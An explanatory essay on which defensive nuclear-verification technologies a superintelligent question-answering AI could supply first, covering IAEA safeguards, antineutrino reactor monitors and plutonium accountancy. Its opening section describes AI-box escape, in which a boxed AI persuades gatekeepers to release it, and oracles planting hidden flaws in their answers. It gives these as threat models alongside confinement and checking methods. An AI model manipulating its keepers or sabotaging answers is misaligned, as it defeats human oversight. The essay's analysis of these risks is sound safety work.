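# Defensive nuclear technologies that a superintelligent question-answering system could supply first

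## The proposal and the nuclear safeguards it would build on

An answerer is an AI system that only answers questions, which AI safety researchers call an oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the idea its fullest early treatment in *Thinking Inside the Box*. A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes the basic design as a confined system that has no physical manipulators and communicates with people only through text messages. The paper contrasts an oracle with a "genie", which tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and a sovereign AI, which acts on its own goals. A superintelligent answerer would outperform human experts in any field. None exists, so any statement about what one could supply is conjecture.

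Confinement alone would not make such a system safe, because the system might persuade its keepers to release it or give them a technology with a hidden flaw. The companion paper cites informal experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, played the boxed AI and persuaded the human gatekeeper to release him in three of five attempts. The hidden flaw is the bigger worry for nuclear verification, since an instrument that two hostile governments both rely on is of little use once either suspects it. The paper's remedies include testing a random sample of answers that people could work out given enough time, and putting the same question to several differently built systems that cannot communicate. Answers about detectors suit this sort of checking fairly well, because a laboratory can build the device and test it on a known source.

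Even if the checks succeed and every answer is true, a danger remains. The companion paper argues that groups with violently opposed values would still agree on what a safe oracle is (a system that stays in its box and answers accurately), so a safe oracle should be far easier to specify than a safe AI that acts in the world. But a system defined as safe without reference to anyone's values would answer a weapon builder as accurately as an inspector. The paper concedes that an oracle's answers "might in themselves be dangerous". Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises from the spread of true information.

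Many answers about nuclear technology could help both inspectors and people trying to evade them. Knowing exactly how much plutonium could go missing from a plant without being detected in its accounts would help an inspector decide where to add measurements. It would also help a plant manager who had been ordered to remove plutonium avoid detection.

Under defence-first ordering, the keepers of a superintelligent question-answering system would request or release protective answers before any that could help attackers. Safeguards, detection and verification would come first, and the rest later or never. The proposal applies an older idea, differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It aims to shift the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to do harm compared with preventing it at a given level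 of technology and spending. People disagree about whether such a head start would last. Nuclear weapons are a good test case, partly because an existing international inspectorate could use the answers.

### Why fissile material is the chokepoint

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. *Colloquium*, a review of neutrino detectors for nuclear security (Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues, 2020), calls control of this material the field's central concern and traces that view to a 1946 report by David Lilienthal and others. Nuclear knowledge has since spread around the world, including to states without weapons, and nobody can take it back. Fissile material is easier to control because it cannot be copied as knowledge can. Making it takes industrial plant, money and usually years, and every kilogram has a physical location.

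A question-answering system could give only limited help to people trying to build nuclear weapons or to those trying to stop them, because it would supply only knowledge. The main obstacle to building a weapon is getting the fissile material, such as plutonium. Some of the fear about such a system is that good enough answers would make the plants that produce this material cheaper or easier to hide, but this is conjecture. Good enough answers might also help inspectors find the plants, though monitoring them would still require physical equipment such as cameras.

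There are two routes to the material. The first is to enrich natural uranium, which is nearly all uranium-238 and less than one per cent uranium-235, the fissile isotope. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to a few per cent, while international rules class uranium as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. The same technology can produce both, so even a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel needs inspectors.

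The other route uses plutonium made in a reactor. Plutonium is very rare in nature, but uranium-238 turns into it after capturing a neutron, so any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes some. The plutonium is mixed into intensely radioactive spent fuel, and a reprocessing plant must separate it chemically before it can be used in a weapon. A state on this route therefore needs both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, but only the reactor is necessary for generating electricity. The two routes share so little equipment that monitoring reactors does not reveal a hidden enrichment plant.

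### What the IAEA does

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the existing safeguards system, which uses inspections, measurements and records to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The system is based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. States that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons commit to concluding comprehensive safeguards agreements, under which they declare all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognises (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) accept safeguards at selected facilities under voluntary agreements.

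Most of the daily work of safeguards is bookkeeping. A state reports what each facility holds and what moves in and out, and inspectors compare the reports with what they count, weigh and sample on site. The IAEA describes this material accountancy as the basis of its checks on declared material, with tamper-proof seals and cameras as a complement. These save inspectors a great deal of measuring. If an inspector seals a cask of spent fuel and the seal is intact a year later, nobody has to open the cask. The IAEA calls this unbroken record continuity of knowledge. When a seal breaks or a camera fails, the record lapses, and inspectors have to measure the contents again or accept some doubt about them.

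The purpose of nuclear safeguards is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", a phrase quoted in a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit. Diversion is the removal of declared material from peaceful use. "Timely" and "significant quantities" have numerical definitions.

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* reproduces the definition and values from the IAEA's 2022 glossary: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235. The figures allow for losses in processing, and the glossary warns against confusing them with critical masses. The inspectorate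 uses them in planning to decide how large a loss its measurements should detect.

The timeliness goal depends on how close the material is to use in a weapon. IAEA training slides give a goal of one month for unirradiated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and twelve months for material that would first need further enrichment or irradiation. These periods roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a device, and they set how often inspectors visit. A very sensitive detection method that takes a year to give a result would therefore be of little use for separated plutonium.

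Until the 1990s the system concentrated on what states had declared. Bernstein and colleagues recount three cases that then exposed a gap in this approach: Iraq's covert weapons programme, North Korea's refusal of certain inspections and uncertainty about South Africa's past programme. Even perfect accounts of declared material are no evidence about an undeclared facility, which is one that a state should have reported but did not. To check that declarations were complete as well as correct, the IAEA introduced the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, a legal document that a state can add to its safeguards agreement. It widens what the state must report and gives inspectors access to more places. The same reform brought satellite imagery and other open sources into the IAEA's assessments.

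The protocol is voluntary, but the IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities only if the state has it in force. According to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news site's account of the IAEA's annual safeguards report for 2025, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force and 138 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA reached this broader conclusion for 75 of those 138. For the other 63, it concluded only that declared material remained in peaceful activities, because it was still evaluating possible undeclared activities. In a June statement to the IAEA's board, the European Union's diplomatic service treated the agreement and the protocol together as "the current verification standard" (EEAS, 2026), though 44 states with comprehensive agreements did not have the protocol in force in the 2025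 count.

### The size of the job

In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states. Sada El-Balad reports that it carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications that year at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

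An IAEA leaflet lists 1,286 facilities and locations, 2,805 verifications, 1,416 cameras and 967 samples for 2015. Over the following ten years, the number of sites grew by about 9 per cent and the number of visits by somewhat less, while the number of cameras fell slightly. In both years, inspectors made an average of a little over two visits per site. The real distribution must be very uneven, since some material calls for monthly checks and some for yearly ones, but the low average shows how much monitoring depends on seals, cameras and paperwork.

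The same leaflet counts 200,110 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards in 2015, and inspectors aim to notice the loss of just one. The task is easier than that ratio suggests, because inspectors check the material plant by plant and much of it sits in discrete fuel assemblies that they can count. Still, the ratio explains why small gains in measurement matter so much to the people who do this work, and why the IAEA keeps a list of technical capabilities it wants.

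The IAEA published that list in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), which names the 17 capabilities that most need outside support. The regular budget pays for inspections, but improvements depend heavily on voluntary contributions from governments and other partners, and the document describes a growing workload and "strained budgets". The list is probably the closest thing available to a ready-made set of questions for a question-answering system, although only some of its entries can be posed as questions.

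### Four questions about any defensive answer

The value of a true answer to the defence depends first on whether the obstacle is missing knowledge, cost or consent. The IAEA's 17 priorities involve a mix of these obstacles. Determining the age of uranium and plutonium in environmental samples looks like a scientific problem, as does working out how to safeguard small modular reactors and the reactors that power ships. Replacing worn-out laboratory instruments on time is a matter of money. A question-answering system might help there too by finding a cheaper instrument, though this is conjecture, and someone would still have to pay for it.

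Consent is the hardest for a question-answering system to supply. Some states with little or no nuclear material have a "small quantities protocol" to their safeguards agreement. Its original text restricts the IAEA so much that the agency no longer draws any conclusion about states that keep it. According to a 2025 IAEA report, the agency's board authorised a revised text in 2005, and a state can adopt it through an exchange of letters. Eleven states still had the old text when the 2025 figures came out, and no scientific discovery would make them adopt the new one.

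The risk of publishing an answer also depends on who can use it. An inspector with a legal right of entry, an intelligence service and a military planner may all want to know where something is, for very different purposes. Answers that are useful only to someone who already has access to a plant, or only to a government with a large budget, can be published fairly safely. Publication is riskier if any competent engineer could act on the answer, or if it helps a facility's owner at least as much as its inspector.

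It also matters whether knowing the method helps someone evade it. Some methods lose most of their effectiveness once the other side understands them, while others still work because they rely on chance or on a physical signal that is very hard to suppress. Unannounced inspections rely on chance, since a state may know how they work and still not know when the next one will come. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* applies the same principle when it recommends choosing which answers to test at random, and only after the system has given them. Keeping a method secret also weakens deterrence, and the IAEA states the objective of safeguards as deterrence through early detection. A detector that nobody has heard of may catch a violator, but it cannot deter one. If an answerer produced a new method, its keepers would have to choose between publishing it to deter violators and keeping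 it secret to surprise them.

The last question is whether the method needs the inspected state's cooperation. Seals, cameras and accounts do, as does any other equipment that has to be on the site, but satellite images do not. Cooperative methods can be far more precise, but they stop working if the state ends its cooperation. The IAEA (2026) reported such a loss in Iran, where it stopped all verification in the field in February 2026. Methods that work from outside can continue after cooperation ends, though they usually reveal much less, and they are often the only ones available in the states that most need watching.

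## Monitoring reactors by their antineutrinos

An antineutrino is a particle with no electric charge and almost no mass, and it passes through concrete, steel and rock so easily that no practical shield can stop it. A large power reactor emits about 10²¹ antineutrinos every second. An inspector could therefore use a detector outside the reactor building to determine whether the reactor is running, at what power, and roughly how much of that power comes from plutonium. *First Measurement of Neutrino Emissions from Spent Nuclear Fuel* (Abrahão, Almazan and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1978 proposal by Borovoi and Mikaelyan, and its first use to the Rovno power station in 1985. Forty years later, the method is still not part of routine safeguards, and at least for detectors close to a reactor, the reasons have more to do with what inspectors need than with physics.

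### From fission to two flashes of light

When a uranium or plutonium nucleus splits, it usually leaves two fragments with too many neutrons to be stable. Each fragment sheds the excess by beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron and an antineutrino. A fragment decays this way three times on average, so one fission produces about six antineutrinos. Most of the decays take less than a minute, so the flow of antineutrinos follows the reactor's power almost in real time.

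Most detectors register antineutrinos by inverse beta decay, in which an antineutrino strikes a proton (the nucleus of a hydrogen atom) and produces a neutron and a positron, the electron's positively charged antiparticle. These two are heavier than the proton, so the antineutrino needs at least 1.8 MeV (million electronvolts) of energy to make up the difference. About three-quarters of reactor antineutrinos have less.

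The reaction is recognisable because it gives a double signal. The positron travels about a centimetre and annihilates with an electron, producing a first flash in a scintillator, a liquid or plastic that glows when charged particles cross it. The neutron slows down and scatters until another nucleus captures it, producing a second flash about 10 to 200 microseconds later and 5 to 15 cm away. Radioactivity and cosmic rays constantly cause single flashes, but seldom two with this spacing. Designers usually add an element that captures neutrons quickly, to leave less time for an unrelated flash to occur by chance. Gadolinium, the usual choice for liquids, shortens the average wait from about 200 microseconds to about 28 and raises the energy of the second signal from 2.2 to 8 MeV.

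Uranium-235 and plutonium-239 split into different mixtures of fragments, and the fragments of uranium-235 emit more energetic antineutrinos. More of these antineutrinos exceed the 1.8 MeV detection threshold, and the detection reaction becomes more likely as their energy rises. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that, together, these effects give uranium-235 about 50 per cent more detectable antineutrinos per fission than plutonium-239.

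That difference lets the method track changes in the fuel as well as the reactor's power. In a typical pressurised-water reactor, uranium-235 accounts for about 65 per cent of fissions at the start of a fuel cycle and 45 per cent at the end (Li, 2019, *Far-Field Monitoring of Reactor Antineutrinos for Nonproliferation*). Plutonium that has built up in the fuel makes up most of the difference. The antineutrino count therefore falls by 6 to 12 per cent over a cycle of a year or more, even if the power stays constant. An inspector could compare the measured decline with the decline expected from the operator's declarations. The detector must be very stable, because a drift of a few per cent in its response would look like a change in the fuel.

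### The event rate and San Onofre

For antineutrinos of a given energy, the number that a detector counts is

N = ε × φ × σ × N_T × P ÷ (4πL²)

Here φ is the number of antineutrinos the reactor emits in the counting period and L is the distance to the detector. Dividing φ by 4πL², the area of a sphere of radius L, gives the number that cross each square centimetre at the detector. The cross-section σ is the effective target area that one proton presents to an antineutrino, roughly 10⁻⁴³ cm², and N_T is the number of protons in the detector. Antineutrinos switch between three "flavours" as they travel, and only one flavour triggers inverse beta decay in the detector. P is the probability that an antineutrino still has that flavour when it arrives, though over tens of metres hardly any have switched. The efficiency ε is the share of real reactions still counted after the rules for rejecting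 false ones are applied. Adding up the result over all energies above 1.8 MeV gives the total count.

The best-known test of the formula for safeguards purposes took place at the San Onofre nuclear power station in California. Bowden, Bernstein and colleagues describe the detector, called SONGS1, in *Experimental Results from an Antineutrino Detector for Cooperative Monitoring of Nuclear Reactors*. It held 0.64 tonnes of scintillator with added gadolinium in four steel cells, surrounded by half a metre of water or polyethylene. Plastic panels on five sides detected cosmic-ray muons so that the computer could discard the signals they caused. The detector stood 24.5 m from the core of a reactor with 3.4 gigawatts of thermal power, in a tendon gallery, a concrete passage beneath the reactor building that staff enter every two or three years to check reinforcing cables.

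A perfect detector of that size would have registered about 3,800 reactions a day. SONGS1 had an estimated efficiency of 10.7 per cent, because its small cells let much of the energy escape and the selection rules were strict. The team therefore expected 407 ± 75 counts a day. The detector recorded 105 antineutrino-like pairs a day with the reactor off for refuelling in spring 2006, and 564 a day at full power. The difference, 459 ± 16 a day, is the antineutrino signal, and it agrees with the prediction.

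The detector also ran unattended for months at a time and sent its results out by modem. Bowden and colleagues emphasize this because inspectors' working days are the main cost of safeguarding reactors. But the team could measure the background directly only when the reactor was off, about once every year and a half.

The count rate falls with the square of the distance from the reactor. At 25 km, about a thousand times further away, the 459 counts a day would fall by a factor of about a million, and SONGS1 would record one antineutrino every six years. The table extends the calculation to a reactor of 50 megawatts. *Report of the Topical Group on Neutrino Applications for Snowmass 2021* (Bowden, Link and Wang, 2022) uses a reactor of this size as the test case for finding a hidden reactor. The calculation uses the efficiency of SONGS1 throughout and leaves out changes of flavour.

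| Distance | Counts in a detector like SONGS1, 3,400 MW reactor | Detector mass for one count a day, 3,400 MW reactor | Detector mass for one count a day, 50 MW reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5 m | 459 a day | 1.4 kg | 95 kg |
| 1 km | one in 4 days | 2.3 tonnes | 160 tonnes |
| 10 km | one a year | 230 tonnes | 16,000 tonnes |
| 25 km | one in 6 years | 1,450 tonnes | 99,000 tonnes |
| 50 km | one in 25 years | 5,800 tonnes | 395,000 tonnes |

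An independent figure supports the scaling. Li gives about one reaction a day in 1,000 tonnes of water for each gigawatt of reactor power at 26 km. Scaling the 3,800 reactions at San Onofre to that distance gives about 1.5. Li's figure should be lower, because water contains less hydrogen than the San Onofre scintillator and a sizeable fraction of the antineutrinos change flavour over 26 km.

### Moving the detector above ground

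SONGS1 sat about 10 m below the surface, where the ground and the building absorbed part of the cosmic radiation. Many reactors have no such underground gallery, so physicists have spent much of the time since then trying to make a detector work above ground. The main difficulty is fast neutrons from cosmic rays, because a single one can imitate an antineutrino's double signal. The neutron makes a first flash when it knocks a proton loose and a second when a nucleus captures it.

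Two American experiments did much to show that the problem can be solved. Symmetry's *Mobile Neutrino Lab makes its debut* described Virginia Tech's miniCHANDLER, a 176-pound (80 kg) detector in a road trailer, shortly before it began work. The detector had 320 plastic cubes about 6 cm wide, with thin sheets between them that captured the neutrons. PROSPECT was much larger, with 3.7 tonnes of liquid scintillator in 154 long segments, and recorded large numbers of antineutrinos at a research reactor. Both used lithium-6 instead of gadolinium. When lithium-6 captures a neutron, the products stop within a hundredth of a millimetre or so, so the second flash shows which segment the neutron had reached. In PROSPECT's liquid, the shape of the light pulse also differed between heavy and light particles. Position, timing and pulse shape together cut the background by several orders of magnitude.

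Liquid scintillator can leak and some kinds burn, so a detector for power stations would ideally be solid. *A prototype reactor-antineutrino detector based on 6Li-doped pulse-shaping-discriminating plastic scintillator* (Benevides Rodrigues, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) describes one built with 60 kg of a newer plastic that contains lithium-6. The prototype has 36 bars, each 50 cm long with a light sensor at both ends. They are grouped into nine modules of about 8 kg, which one person can carry, but the polyethylene shield around them weighs 885 kg. The team calibrated the detector with cosmic-ray muons and used natural radon as a further check on its response, so it needs no radioactive sources, which may not be available at a power station. In tests it correctly identified neutron events of the kind that imitate antineutrinos. Its performance at a reactor has only been predicted, and the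 team thinks that practical monitoring from tens of metres away needs a few hundred kilograms or more.

The prototype is part of the Mobile Antineutrino Demonstrator (MAD), a project led by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that aims to build a tonne-scale detector. *The Mobile Antineutrino Demonstrator Project* (Bowden, 2023) describes the goal as a system that could run at essentially any reactor, needing only electricity from the host. *Status of the MAD Project and Construction Details* (Bernard, 2024) reported on its construction, and *Near-field Antineutrino Application Developments in the U.S* (Bowden, 2025) presented it at an IAEA technical meeting. The most recent description, *Enhancing Angular Sensitivity of Segmented Antineutrino Detectors for Reactor Monitoring* (Crow, Dornfest and colleagues, July 2026), lists a 238 kg part made of long bars and a 413 kg part made of small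 blocks, for a total of about 650 kg. The project does not seem to have published a measurement at a reactor yet.

### Spent fuel, and a smaller kind of detector

Fuel keeps emitting antineutrinos after the reactor shuts down, because some fission products take years to decay. If the seal on a cask of spent fuel breaks, inspectors might be able to confirm the contents with an antineutrino detector instead of opening the cask.

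Abrahão and colleagues published the first quantitative measurement of these leftover antineutrinos in 2025, using old data. The Double Chooz experiment ran two large underground detectors near a French power station with two reactors, and both reactors happened to be off at once four times in 2017. In 17.2 days of usable data from these periods, the detector 400 m from the cores recorded 106 ± 18 antineutrinos in the relevant energy range, compared with a predicted 88 ± 7. The chance that random fluctuation alone would produce a signal that large is well below one in a million.

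The measurement was careful, but it is a long way from an inspection tool. The antineutrinos came partly from spent fuel in the cooling pools and partly from fuel still in the two shut-down cores, and the detector could not tell them apart. The detector records about 900 antineutrinos a day when both reactors are running. With both shut down, it recorded only about six a day, along with several times as many background events. The detectable rate from a typical fuel assembly also falls a hundredfold within 15 hours of shutdown and a thousandfold within two and a half years. After ten years, more than 90 per cent of what remains comes from yttrium-90, whose antineutrinos reach only 2.28 MeV, barely above the detection threshold. Old fuel in dry casks, where a check would be most welcome, is therefore the hardest to measure. Bowden, Link and Wang judged that measuring it "appears possible,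 but very technically challenging".

Another reaction may lead to smaller detectors. In coherent scattering, an antineutrino bounces off a whole nucleus, which recoils slightly. The reaction has no energy threshold, and its probability grows with the square of the number of neutrons in the nucleus, so a few kilograms of a heavy element can replace a much larger mass of scintillator. CONUS+, an experiment at the Leibstadt power station in Switzerland, reported detecting reactor antineutrinos by this method in 2025. *Analysis of CONUS+ run 2* (2026) describes the second run, which used 5.6 kg of germanium crystals 20.7 m from a 3.6-gigawatt core.

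After uranium-238 captures a neutron, it emits two antineutrinos on its way to becoming plutonium, both below the 1.8 MeV threshold for inverse beta decay. In principle, a detector without a threshold could register them, and counting them would be close to counting new plutonium directly. In practice, coherent scattering is still mainly a subject of physics research. The recoil shrinks with the square of the antineutrino's energy, and there is no second flash to confirm that an event was real. The CONUS+ team continuously flushes the crystal chamber with radon-free air to keep the background down, and one of its three new crystals did not work after installation.

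### The long-range detector at Boulby

The most ambitious plan was WATCHMAN, an American and British project to monitor the two reactors at Hartlepool from 26 km away. It would have placed 6,000 tonnes of water containing dissolved gadolinium 1.1 km underground in Boulby mine, in the north of England. Li, who described the plan for the collaboration in 2019, expected excavation and construction to begin in 2020 and the detector to record about 1,000 antineutrinos in two years. The collaborators wanted to know whether they could confirm the reactors' declared periods of operation, and whether they could detect one reactor while the other was running. Boulby was suitable because most of the antineutrinos there would have come from Hartlepool, and only about 15 per cent from all the world's other reactors combined.

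Nobody built the detector, and the plan turned into a proposal for a somewhat larger one called AIT-NEO. By October 2024, Wilson, Armitage and colleagues were referring to AIT-NEO in the past tense, writing in *Remote Reactor Ranging via Antineutrino Oscillations* that it "was a proposed project". Reviving it would be difficult. Wilson and colleagues note that Britain's gas-cooled reactors, including Hartlepool, were due to close by 2028. UKRI, the British public research funder, also plans to cut Boulby's operational budget by 40 per cent.

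Wilson and colleagues simulated the larger detector to see whether it could measure the distance to a reactor as well as count its antineutrinos. This is possible in principle because antineutrinos change flavour as they travel, which leaves a pattern in the energy spectrum that depends on distance. The detector would have registered 7.65 counts a day from Hartlepool and 0.20 from a two-reactor station at Heysham, 149 km away. The team concluded that the water-based design could not measure distances to remote reactors in a reasonable time, though other designs might.

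Hidden reactors would be even harder to detect, since they are likely to be much smaller than Hartlepool's. Li notes that even a 10-megawatt reactor could make a few kilograms of plutonium a year. For the 50-megawatt test case, Bowden, Link and Wang cite an idealized estimate that a million-tonne water detector could discover the reactor within a year from 200 km away. That estimate assumes no cosmic-ray background and few other reactors nearby, as in the southern hemisphere. With as many reactors around as in central Europe, the range drops to 50 km. When researchers included cosmic rays and realistic instruments, they found a practical limit of 20 to 35 km for water detectors. Reaching that range took a tank of about 50,000 tonnes, and a larger tank added little. A circle of 35 km radius is about the size of Rhode Island, so searching even a medium-sized country would take dozens of detectors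 as large as the largest of this kind ever built. According to Bernstein and colleagues, detecting nuclear explosions by their antineutrinos looks even less feasible.

### What inspectors and diplomats said they wanted

By 2019 physicists had shown that monitoring from close range works. The US National Nuclear Security Administration then paid for a study of whether anyone would use it. For that study, *Nu Tools*, Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021) interviewed 41 experts between May and December 2020, most of whom were safeguards inspectors, reactor designers and operators, or policy specialists rather than physicists. *Nu Tools* judged each proposed use by four criteria: someone had to need a new capability, there had to be an antineutrino signal, an existing detector had to be able to register it, and that detector had to fit the users' limits on cost, staff and time.

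Monitoring ordinary reactors, the use that physicists had promoted for decades, failed the first criterion. For the vast majority of reactors under IAEA safeguards, the experts were satisfied with the tools they had and did not see a specific role for antineutrinos. Their view makes sense because fuel for an ordinary reactor comes in large, numbered assemblies that an inspector can count and seal into the reactor vessel, whereas an antineutrino count is an average over the whole core. Counting assemblies is cheaper and a more direct way to check whether fuel is missing. Several interviewees also had the impression that physicists were promoting the technology without having learned much about the people who would use it.

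Akindele and colleagues ruled out the search for covert reactors on the last criterion. They found that the necessary detector size, observation time, distance and background "preclude consideration" of antineutrino detectors for discovering reactors or monitoring them without the owner's cooperation. The search therefore depends on satellite images and other methods.

Interviewees did express some interest in antineutrino detectors. Advanced reactors raise new difficulties for safeguards, and some designs have no fuel assemblies to count. In a molten-salt reactor, the fuel is dissolved in a circulating liquid, so a measurement that averages over the whole core becomes an advantage. Policy experts also saw a possible place for detectors in future nuclear deals, where a state might agree to shut a reactor down or run it within limits, but refuse to let foreign inspectors move freely inside.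 A detector near the building could confirm that the state was keeping its promise while revealing little else. Interviewees also identified monitoring dry casks of spent fuel as a real need that antineutrinos might meet, and assessing a damaged reactor after an accident as a use that required more study.

Neutrino physicists and nuclear engineers carried out the study, and several of them build these detectors. They would presumably have liked to find uses, so their negative findings deserve more trust than their positive ones. Interest expressed in an interview is also not a commitment to buy, and the study found no use compelling enough to justify adopting the technology at that time. Still, the interest in new reactor types fits the IAEA's 2026 list of priorities, which includes methods for safeguarding small modular reactors and ship reactors.

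### Plutonium from fusion plants

Antineutrino detectors could also monitor fusion power stations, a use outside the study's seven categories, though no such station exists yet. The usual design fuses two forms of hydrogen, which releases many neutrons, and contains no uranium or plutonium. But an operator could secretly make plutonium by exposing uranium to those neutrons. Some of the uranium would inevitably split, and this fission would produce antineutrinos in a plant that should have no fission.

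Glaser, Goldston and Huber (2025), in *Detectability of Covert Fissile Material Production in Nuclear Fusion Reactors*, simulated a one-tonne plastic detector 25 m from a 1,500-megawatt fusion plant. They considered two designs for the blanket, the layer around the plasma that absorbs the neutrons. One uses a molten salt and the other contains liquid lead and lithium. Their reference case produced about 8 kg of plutonium in a month, which is one significant quantity, and generated 60 to 85 megawatts of fission power. The resulting antineutrino signal was well above the background in both designs.

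Slow production is harder to rule out. Running the detector longer lowers the rate of production it can exclude, but the total that could have accumulated unnoticed still grows with the square root of time. Finding no fission antineutrinos could by itself rule out the production of 8 kg over about four and a half years for the lead-lithium design, but over only about eight months for the molten salt. The salt performs worse mainly because ordinary operation turns some of its fluorine into a radioactive form that also emits antineutrinos.

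The results come entirely from simulation. Most of the fissions would involve uranium-238 and very fast neutrons, and Glaser and colleagues had to calculate the antineutrino yield, an important input, because it has never been measured for that combination. This may still be the most convincing new use, because inspectors would only need to determine whether any fission is occurring, when there should be none, and designers could reserve space for the detector before construction. Inspectors would not have to rely on antineutrinos alone, since any uranium found on the site would already be suspicious.

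### What a better answer could change

How much a superintelligent answerer could add is conjecture, but the rate formula limits the possible gains. The cross-section σ is fixed by nature, so better detectors cannot increase it. Efficiency can improve, but not by enough to transform the method. A detector with the mass of SONGS1 and perfect efficiency would count about nine times as many antineutrinos at the same distance. By the inverse-square law, it could therefore count antineutrinos at the same rate as SONGS1 from about three times as far away, or 75 m from the reactor instead of 25 m.

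There is more room for new ideas in reducing background, which is why detectors needed to be underground and why water tanks beyond 50,000 tonnes bring little benefit. Much of the recent progress came from better plastics and better ways of sorting pulses, both of which an answerer might plausibly improve. It might also improve the reconstruction of direction, which would help separate one reactor from another. Crow and colleagues are working on this with pattern-matching software, but the neutron already leaves the collision with a spread of about 26 degrees and then scatters repeatedly, so a single event gives only a faint indication of where the antineutrino came from. A better algorithm could extract more information from each event, but it would not remove that spread.

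The system could also fill gaps in nuclear data. Predicting a reactor's antineutrino output means adding up thousands of beta decays, and for years the standard predictions were slightly higher than the measurements. Newer calculations have corrected the total. A sufficiently accurate prediction would let inspectors judge a reactor from its absolute antineutrino count, without first tracking it from an agreed starting point.

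Detector costs have already fallen a good deal without help from AI. Li recalls that gadolinium cost $100 per gram in the early 2000s, so the six tonnes needed for WATCHMAN would have cost $600 million, and that the price has since fallen by a few orders of magnitude. A question-answering system that found an equally large saving on light sensors or excavation might make a few regional detectors affordable, but they would probably still be unattractive because a satellite can cover the same ground for less.

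The remaining variable is distance, which depends mostly on consent. Moving a detector from 100 m to 25 m multiplies the count by sixteen, more than any conceivable improvement in efficiency, and requires only the owner's permission. Akindele and colleagues found that siting always involves a trade-off between signal strength and intrusiveness. Better engineering can help with consent indirectly, because a smaller detector that needs no shield or special room would be easier to accept, but a government that wants no monitoring at all would still refuse it.

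Publishing these improvements would carry little risk, because even an operator who knows everything about antineutrino detectors can neither run a reactor without emitting antineutrinos nor block them. The operator could still try to tamper with the equipment or its data, so inspectors would have to protect both with seals and encryption, as they do for other instruments.

A perfect reactor monitor would close only one of the two routes to fissile material. A state that knows its reactors are reliably monitored might enrich uranium instead. Enrichment involves no fission, so an enrichment plant emits far too few antineutrinos to detect at any useful distance, and a hidden plant is generally harder to find than a hidden reactor.

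## Accounting for nuclear material in plants that process it in bulk

Inspectors can count the fuel assemblies at a reactor, but they can't count nuclear material that is a liquid, powder or gas. Safeguards specialists call plants that process material in these forms bulk-handling facilities. A reprocessing plant chops up spent fuel and dissolves it in nitric acid, and the plutonium then moves through pipes and tanks as a liquid. A plant that makes mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel blends plutonium and uranium powders, and an enrichment plant usually handles uranium as a gas. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) counted about 25 bulk-handling facilities in operation, most of them enrichment plants.

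To find out how much plutonium a tank holds, the operator weighs the liquid or finds its volume, has a laboratory measure the concentration in a sample, and multiplies the two. Every step adds error. Some plutonium also ends up where nobody can sample it properly: a little stays in the chopped metal cladding, some leaves with the waste, and powder sticks in the cracks and corners of the equipment.

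### Material unaccounted for

About once a year, the operator stops the plant, cleans it out and measures everything in it. The accountants then calculate

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

where MUF stands for material unaccounted for. If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg, ships 690 kg and finds 105 kg at the end, its MUF is 5 kg. That does not mean that anyone took 5 kg. Kuperman and colleagues list residue in the process lines, scrap that is hard to measure, poor estimates and incompetence as causes, along with theft and diversion. A plant can also seem to gain material. According to CNIC's *Japan's Plutonium Inventory for 2005*, a Japanese campaign group's review of official figures, the reprocessing plant at Tokai had 0.6 kg more plutonium than it should have had.

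How much MUF matters depends on the size of the measurement errors, and on whether they cancel out. Shoman, Honnold and colleagues (2025), in *MPACT Safeguards Modeling*, use a standard model from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States:

measured amount = true amount × (1 + r + s)

The random error r changes with every measurement, so it tends to average out. The systematic error s stays the same until someone recalibrates the instrument. If an operator measures 100 equal batches with a random error of 1 per cent each, the error in the total is about 0.1 per cent. But if the scale reads 1 per cent too high throughout, the total is 1 per cent too high. For a plant that processes tonnes of plutonium a year, small systematic errors are therefore the main problem.

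### How small a loss the accounts can detect

The standard deviation of MUF, written σ, summarises all these errors by measuring how far MUF typically differs from zero when nothing is missing. The inspectorate picks a threshold and raises an alarm if MUF exceeds it. The false-alarm rate is the chance of an alarm when nothing is missing, and the detection probability is the chance of an alarm when a given amount is missing. Lowering the threshold raises both. An advisory group to the IAEA recommended a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent, with false alarms below 5 per cent.

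If errors follow the usual bell curve, a threshold of 1.645σ gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. When an amount M is missing, the curve has the same shape but centres on M instead of zero. For 95 per cent of it to lie above the threshold, M has to be another 1.645σ higher, so the smallest loss that meets both targets is

M = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

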